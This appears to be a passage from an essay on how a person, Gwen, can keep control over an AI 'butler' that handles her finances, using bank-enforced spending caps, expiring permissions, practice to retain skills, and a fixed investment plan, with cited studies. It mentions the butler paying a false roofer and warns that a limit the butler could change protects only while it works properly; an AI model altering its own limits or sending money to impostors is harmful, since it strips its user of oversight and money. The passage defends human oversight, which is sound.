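Several of the "no" answers depend on how Gwen has set up the butler. She can limit how much damage it could do with a mortgage, even though the mortgage is still important. This gives her more choices than accepting or refusing each step.

A spending cap limits how much money the butler can lose. Suppose the butler can pay existing creditors up to 10% more than their last bill, but can send no more than $200 to anyone new. The $900 payment to the false roofer would have failed. Gwen would also have to approve a payment that large to a real roofer herself, but she rarely hires one. The bank should enforce the cap, because a limit that the butler can change protects her only while the butler works properly.

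There is some evidence that people benefit from limits they set for themselves. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) describes an experiment in which a bank in the Philippines offered randomly chosen customers an account from which they couldn't withdraw until a date or an amount they had picked. Only 28% accepted, but after a year average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among all the customers offered the account, including those who declined, than in the control group. The experiment shows that a firm limit can work, but it doesn't show how well Gwen's would work, because the accounts restrained people's own spending rather than a machine's.

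Expiry dates deal with permissions that nobody remembers granting. Gwen could let the butler's access to each account lapse after a year unless she renews it. Research on subscriptions suggests that this would make a difference. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney (2023) found that cancellations jumped when people had to enter the details of a new payment card to keep a subscription. Many customers had apparently been paying for services they didn't want enough to renew. The researchers estimated that this inattention raised sellers' revenue by 14% to more than 200%, depending on the service.

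Some of those people may have cancelled only because updating a card is a nuisance, and Gwen might likewise lose a useful permission by accident. A bigger risk is that she renews everything without thinking, as she approved the shopping lists. To avoid this, she could do each task herself before renewing the butler's permission to do it, for example by paying one month's bills. The permissions should also expire in different months, so that she doesn't have to review them all in one evening.

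Practice can help her keep the ability to take a task back, but it has to include the thinking. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan their instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these mental tasks.

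The study had only 16 pilots and no group that had followed a practice schedule, so it can't show that regular practice prevents the loss. It does suggest that Gwen would learn little from typing in account numbers and should instead practise working out what is due, noticing whether an amount looks wrong, and deciding what to pay first if money is short.

Suppose that paying one month's bills takes her three hours a year, going through her accounts every three months takes eight, and renewing five permissions takes under two. These measures would then take about 13 hours a year, a quarter of the 52 hours she would need to study every weekly shopping list. In return, she would be able to take back the bills, which she can't do now, and probably her savings too after a year or two.

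At step 6 she would also need a simpler portfolio. She could write a one-page plan that states what the money is for, how much she could bear to lose and which two or three broad funds she will use. The butler could then buy and sell within that plan but not change it. She might earn slightly less than if the butler had complete freedom, but she could understand her own statements.

Caps and expiry dates do little for step 7, where the butler spends nothing and needs no access, so Gwen has to change what she asks for. The butler could gather the facts about the other city and arrange a weekend there, without recommending an answer. She could write down which way she is leaning, and why, before asking the butler what she has overlooked. She would still be delegating hours of research, and she might still turn down the job.
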